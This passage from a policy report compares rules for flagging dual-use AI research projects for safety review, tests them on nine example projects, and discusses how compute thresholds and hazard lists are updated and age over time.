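For biology and chemistry, the capabilities of concern are those listed by Pannu and colleagues. No equivalent list exists for cyber, so we assume the funder adds one entry for attacking a network without step-by-step human guidance.

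The dataset rule can use a lower limit than a trigger based on data alone, because the second condition should remove many of the extra projects that the lower limit would capture.

### Nine projects as a test

Four of the test projects are ones that a specialist in weapons or hacking would reasonably want to see before they ran, though not necessarily stop:

- the toxic-molecule project
- the bacteriophage genomes
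- a version of Evo 2 fine-tuned on viruses that infect people
- the network-attack agents built by Singer and colleagues.

The fine-tuned Evo 2 was itself safety research, carried out by some of Bloomfield and colleagues.

The other five are harmless controls, at least as far as weapons and hacking are concerned:

- a model that predicts drought resistance from wheat genomes
- a small model trained to find labelling mistakes in antibody measurements for coronavirus variants
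- a tool that uses a leading commercial model to sort captured malware for an antivirus company
- the historian who transcribes letters with the same commercial model
- OpenAI's video generator Sora, which Epoch AI believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, though it calls this estimate speculative.

The table treats every project as if somebody proposed it today, using current commercial models with a High rating in cyber.

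| Trigger or rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own training compute above 10^25 FLOP | None | All four | Video generator |
| Field is biology, chemistry or computer security | All four | None | Wheat model, label checker, malware sorter |
| Training data at BDL-1 or above | Fine-tuned Evo 2 | Toxic molecules, bacteriophages, attack agents | Label checker |
| Uses a model with a High rating in any area | Attack agents | Toxic molecules, bacteriophages, fine-tuned Evo 2 | Malware sorter, historian |
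| Names a capability of concern | Toxic molecules, fine-tuned Evo 2, attack agents | Bacteriophages | None |
| Dataset rule | Fine-tuned Evo 2 | Toxic molecules, bacteriophages, attack agents | None |
| Model rule | Attack agents | Toxic molecules, bacteriophages, fine-tuned Evo 2 | Malware sorter |
| Reader rule, before the reader decides | Toxic molecules, fine-tuned Evo 2, attack agents | Bacteriophages | Label checker, malware sorter |
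| Reader rule, after the reader decides | The same three, if the reader is right | Bacteriophages | None, if the reader is right |

Nine projects can illustrate these rules but are far too few to validate them. Nobody independent decided which four deserve review, and the rules came after the projects, so they probably fit these cases better than they would fit new ones. In a real test, specialists would first decide which proposals in a random sample of past ones deserved review. Several clerks would then apply each rule separately to see how often they disagreed.

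Adding a second condition stops the dataset trigger from flagging the label checker and the model trigger from flagging the historian, without losing any hits in this small set. The model rule still flags the malware sorter because "cyber" covers defence as well as attack. The dataset and model rules flag different projects, so a rule requiring a project to meet both would flag none of the four.

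A dataset rule that started at BDL-2 would have missed the fine-tuned Evo 2, which used plain viral sequences at BDL-1. The model rule's coverage depends on the date, and it might well have missed the attack agents in 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High in cyber.

The table overstates the reliability of what looks like the best single trigger, naming a capability of concern, because it assumes that every team describes its aims fully and that a clerk recognises them. A team that left the aim out of its proposal, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone, would escape the dataset rule even if it had declared the data. Under the reader rule, the data alone would still bring the project to somebody's attention. Any rule that requires two conditions gives an applicant two ways to avoid it, and if one condition depends on the applicant's own wording, the rule is only as reliable as that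 wording.

Only the broad field covers the bacteriophage project, because its data are at BDL-0, its starting models have no tier, and designing such viruses is not clearly on the list of capabilities. Some reviewers would not count this as a failure of the other triggers, since bacteriophages do not infect people. No row of the table, including the broad field, would cover a method like the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

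### Who can change each list

A rule that fits today's projects will fit next year's less well, so somebody has to keep its lists and numbers current.

| List or number | Who can change it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Select agents | The US health and agriculture departments, by regulation | Review at least every two years |
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, by delegated act | "When necessary" |
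| California threshold, 10^26 operations | The state legislature | Official recommendations every year |
| Capability thresholds in company frameworks | The developer | At any time; California requires large developers to review theirs every year |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | A proposed Pathogen Data Board | "Regularly" |

Requiring regular reviews does not guarantee that a list will be updated quickly. The virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak became a select agent only in 2012, although US law already required a review every two years. The 2024 research policy allowed quicker changes because the US government could add agents by updating the guidance, without issuing a new policy.

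The European Commission has more freedom over its compute threshold. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law without passing a new one, though Parliament and the member states can object. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25, and the Commission must amend it when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. According to LexisNexis, the internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026 also gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If so, the Commission may update the threshold before it clarifies those criteria, which are the more flexible part of the test.

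In California, the Department of Technology can only advise. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the department must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the bill's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that these recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass another law to change the definitions. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency change the thresholds itself.

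Developers can update their tiers fastest. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). A funder that refers to a company's tiers would therefore learn of some changes only after they had taken effect. It could avoid this by naming a specific version in its own rule, though that version would gradually go out of date.

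### How quickly a fixed number changes meaning

A compute threshold that at first covers only the largest models can cover hundreds within five years if it is not updated. Rahman and colleagues found two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but over 40 released in 2023. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

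The EU's threshold is probably going the same way. In its latest full count, apparently from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Many developers had published too little to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated it for some models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

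Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. "Notable" means, for example, that a model is widely used, highly cited or among the best at something. Epoch AI's projections for 2030 range from 61 models in a cautious scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306). The two forecasts for 10^26 are fairly close, but they draw on the same database, so they are not independent.

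Both forecasts may be too high for the next few years. Epoch AI's main scenario assumed that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. But the largest known run in Epoch AI's data in July 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3 in early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pre-training, which it attributes to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. Developers may also have done larger runs without publishing enough information to estimate the compute. Even if the count grows more slowly than forecast, it cannot fall, because a model that has passed a fixed threshold stays above it.

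One alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan. But a relative threshold could release a model from review because a competitor had trained a larger one, even if the first model could still help someone build a weapon. It also requires knowing the size of the largest run.

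Another proposal adjusts the compute threshold for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold might then be 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate this adjustment, and that it would not reflect improved defences against misuse.

Ageing also changes how combinations work. If nearly every leading model eventually has a High rating in cyber, research with those models will almost always meet the first half of the model rule, and nearly every computer security project that uses them will go to a committee.

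### Fixed rules and open standards

Bloomfield and colleagues make a strong case for fixed rules. They want data rules to leave little room for "local, subjective decisions", so that committees treat similar projects alike and scientists spend less time arguing about which rules apply. They criticise existing research oversight for asking committees to judge costs and benefits in unfamiliar fields. Fixed rules also help applicants plan, because they can find out before applying whether a rule covers their project.

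A fixed rule misses hazards its drafters did not foresee. Suppose a list catches 80% of hazardous projects when it is new, and each year 15% of the hazardous projects it would have caught move to datasets or models that are not on it. It would then catch only 58% after two years and 42% after four. These rates are invented, but the intervals are real. The July 2026 US policy allows up to four years between reviews, and the select agent list is reviewed every two years. Machine learning probably changes faster than the list of dangerous pathogens.

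An open standard, such as "significant negative societal consequences", applies immediately to a new kind of project. But two universities may apply it differently to the same proposal, and an applicant may not know whether a project needs review until a committee meets. The biosafety staff interviewed by Gillum and colleagues expected this problem. The same trade-off arises in the EU's decision about its threshold, which Bertuzzi describes as a test of how well adaptability fits with legal predictability.

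The EU combines a fixed compute threshold with a power to designate other models, which is a reasonable compromise. A research funder could similarly publish a list of datasets and models that trigger review, while letting its reviewers require review of an unlisted project if they explain why. Publishing those explanations would help other committees decide consistently and would show what the list was missing.

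Even with call-in powers, the triggers need updating, because a reviewer may never see a project that no trigger flagged. A fixed review interval seems to help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, especially where the underlying science was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years", than when they chose the timing themselves. The phrase "when necessary" sets no such interval for the Commission.
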